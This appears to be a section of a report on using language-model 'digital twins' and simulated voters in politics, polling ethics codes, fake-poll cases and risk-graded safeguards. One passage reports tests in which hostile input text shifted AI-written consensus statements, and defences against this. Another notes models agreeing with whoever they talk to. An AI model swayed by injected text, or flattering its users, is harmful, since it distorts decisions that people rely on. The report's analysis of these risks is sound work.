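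### Twins of parties and control by citizens

Gudiño's dissertation of October 2026, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, extends digital twins from citizens to parties. It builds agents for Swiss legislators from their public records, groups them by party and has them deliberate. The agents' statements covered a wider range of the members' views than the parties' official communications did, though mainly for left and centre parties. Such twins raise fewer problems of consent, because legislators already answer to the public for their records, and readers can check the twins against those records.

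The dissertation warns that citizens who trust their digital twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, and that a store of detailed political profiles could help an authoritarian government monitor its citizens. It also examines for whom a twin is accurate, and under which political conditions, instead of treating accuracy as a single figure.

Manipulation is a further risk. Anyone who can influence a twin's input text may be able to influence its answer, and if many twins use the same model, one weakness could affect them all. In tests based on a British deliberation experiment, hostile text changed the overall position of an AI-written consensus statement in 57.9% of cases. Several defences together reduced this to 20.2%, but they also changed 15% of statements when there was no attack. The problem was worst where opinion was evenly divided, which is also where a small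 distortion is most likely to change a decision.

Gudiño proposes two options, neither of which gives a citizen's twin its own vote. If twins represent individuals, citizens should control the model, code and data, and the system should collect as little information about them as possible. If that proves too hard to govern, developers should build twins of elected representatives from public information and use them only to support decisions.

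### When a campaign can use simulated voters

Parties have no need of anyone's authority to try out a slogan, so the standard for campaigns can be lower. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, set out when a party can use a simulated focus group. They start with its purpose:

- **Meaning-making**: the party wants to learn how people form and defend their views when they talk to each other.
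- **Decision support**: the party has some options already and wants to compare them quickly, for example by narrowing down a list of slogans or checking how one would stand up to an attack.

They rule out simulation for meaning-making, even in private brainstorming. Models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, drift out of character and lose minority views, while real groups reveal things through silences, interruptions and alliances. AI can help write the discussion guide or analyse the transcript, but the participants must be human.

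When a simulation is used to support policy decisions, the requirements beyond accuracy depend on how much harm a wrong result would do and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real voters.

| Risk level | Typical use | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| R0, sandbox | Ideas for internal discussion | Prompted personas, with or without voter data |
| R1, operational | Reversible choices, such as scheduling or drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on voter data, with correction by real people where possible |
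| R2, high stakes | Paid advertising and voter targeting | Personas corrected by real people, and a test on real people before anything goes out |

At the highest level, a party can use a simulation to find options to test, but not as authority to adopt them. Novelli told Karpas that parties should not rely on synthetic voters for high-risk choices, such as whether to join an alliance with another party.

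Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented campaign with three messages. Simulated swing voters like message A best, but real focus groups prefer B and object to A for reasons the simulation missed. The party then simulates attacks on B, finds that its cost is a weak point, rewrites it and tests it on people again. The example shows how the method is meant to work but is not evidence that it does. The framework also sets no numerical threshold for an adequate simulation. Novelli and colleagues rate simulation as well suited to comparing messages, although a twin's response to a message still needs a causal test.

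Its advice on organisation may be more useful. A faction in a party could run simulations until one gave the answer it wanted, so the people who commission a simulation should not be the ones who interpret it. Staff should be able to demand a human focus group, and outsiders should audit high-stakes uses. The researchers also want parties to keep running human focus groups regularly, because staff who are out of practice will not be able to interpret one when an important decision comes up.

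More realistic twins need more personal data, including political opinions, and therefore stronger consent and privacy protection, so greater realism is not always preferable. Novelli and colleagues also reject using twins, however accurate, to design attacks on another party's voters, discourage people from voting or refine disinformation. They admit that someone would have to enforce these prohibitions.

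### What polling associations require

The clearest recent rules on simulated opinion come from professional associations. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) changed its code in June 2026. According to AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings are participants or respondents, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. When they release results, they must:

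- identify AI-generated cases and explain how they produced them
- make clear when a sample mixes people and AI
- give the number of human responses
- state what the AI did and how people checked it
- acknowledge the limits of the AI tools.

These duties also apply to results that go only to a client. AAPOR (2026) told its members that it would replace the code's fixed five-year review cycle with more frequent reviews because AI is changing so quickly. AAPOR's task force report, *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), proposes principles for evaluation and human oversight.

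The code makes a simulated poll easier to recognise, but it doesn't set a maximum error. It requires researchers to describe how people validated the AI's output, or to disclose that this information is unknown or unavailable. A firm could therefore comply by admitting that it has no information about validation.

The international code for market and opinion research, issued jointly by the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025), defines an individual as a human being, as distinct from a synthetic persona. It makes researchers responsible for their work whatever technology they use. Researchers must also tell the public when published findings rely on synthetic data or AI, according to *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, an article in ESOMAR's magazine, Research World.

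The code also lets people withdraw from research and have their personal data deleted where this is feasible. Deletion would be simple if the twin were just a file of answers placed in a prompt, but much harder if a developer had trained a model on those answers.

Neither code is law, and a campaign or vendor outside the associations can ignore them. Others can still apply pressure. For example, the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne announced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it would leave synthetic polls out of its averages.

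Someone also has to check that labels are honest. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a polling firm admitted in August 2026 to faking results in two prominent races. In October a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating most of its releases. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that several major aggregators had included Wedgewood's numbers and that AI platforms had repeated them in answers about 15 midterm races. Wedgewood confessed after FiftyPlusOne examined its raw data and asked for comment. These cases involved fraud rather than badly labelled silicon samples, but they show that a methods statement gives little assurance unless outsiders can see the data. AAPOR expects its members to share datasets on request but lets them wait up to a year after publication, which could be long after an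 election.

### Matching safeguards to consequences

A common way to rate a risk is to multiply the severity of the harm by its likelihood. Using a formula from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Dandapani (2026) rates the use of synthetic data in opinion research 4 out of 5 on both, for a "critical" score of 16. Using AI to sort written survey answers scores 12. Dandapani offers these scores only as an illustration. For a new policy question, nobody knows the likelihood of error until real people have answered, so it is safer to choose safeguards based on severity.

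The grading below combines the disclosure rules with the principle that requirements should rise with the stakes.

| Use | Evidence | Disclosure | Human check | Who provides them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretesting a questionnaire | Past cases where simulations found the questions that confused people | A note on methods | A small pilot | Survey firm |
| Shortlisting messages | Correct rankings of similar messages in past experiments | A "simulated" label on internal reports | Focus groups or an experiment before launch | Vendor for the evidence, party for the rest |
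| Publishing an estimate of opinion | Errors on new questions, overall and by group | AAPOR's full list, and no use of the word "poll" for AI data | A random sample that answers the same question | Pollster, with outside access to the data |
| Predicting a policy's effect | Forecasts registered before trials of similar policies | Model, prompts, data and failed tests | A trial or pilot of the policy | Ministry, with independent evaluators |
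| Replacing a consultation | No level of accuracy is enough | Any simulation used in preparing the consultation | The consultation itself | Public body, under rules set by legislators |
| Casting citizens' votes | No level of accuracy is enough | Everything that determines the vote | Each citizen's authorisation and confirmation | Legislature and election authority |

A mistake in pretesting does little harm, because the pilot will probably reveal a bad question before the full survey begins. Readers can't correct a published estimate, so the pollster should correct it before publication using human answers to the same question. Buyers should also ask vendors for forecasts made before the real results existed. A vendor that chooses which tests to publish after seeing the results can make almost any product look good. Verasight made its Senate forecasts in advance and published the result,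 even though its simulation was less accurate than the polling averages.

A ministry that wants to use twins to predict a policy's effects should not be the only judge of whether they work. It may already favour the policy, and it can usually find a version of the simulation whose results support it. Independent evaluators should choose the tests and publish the failures. If a trial is impossible, as with a constitutional change, the ministry can still use a simulation to look for possible problems, but it should not cite the simulated effect as a reason to go ahead.

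Replacing a consultation with digital twins raises a different kind of problem, because consultations do more than count opinions. A resident may know that a road floods every spring, and a model can't report this unless somebody has already written it down. People affected by a decision also have a claim to be heard and to get a reply. The best argument for using twins is that existing consultations mostly attract people with free time and strong views. A simulation might indicate that renters or night-shift workers see a plan differently. The public body should then ask them, perhaps by paying for their time or holding meetings at other hours, since the simulated views may be wrong and the real residents can still object.

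Requiring citizens to confirm each recommended vote would meet the objection about consent, but only if they read what they confirm. Someone who receives 200 recommendations a year may soon approve them all without reading them. Before any binding use, an election authority could run a mock vote in which some recommendations are made to contradict what participants have said they want, and count how many participants notice.
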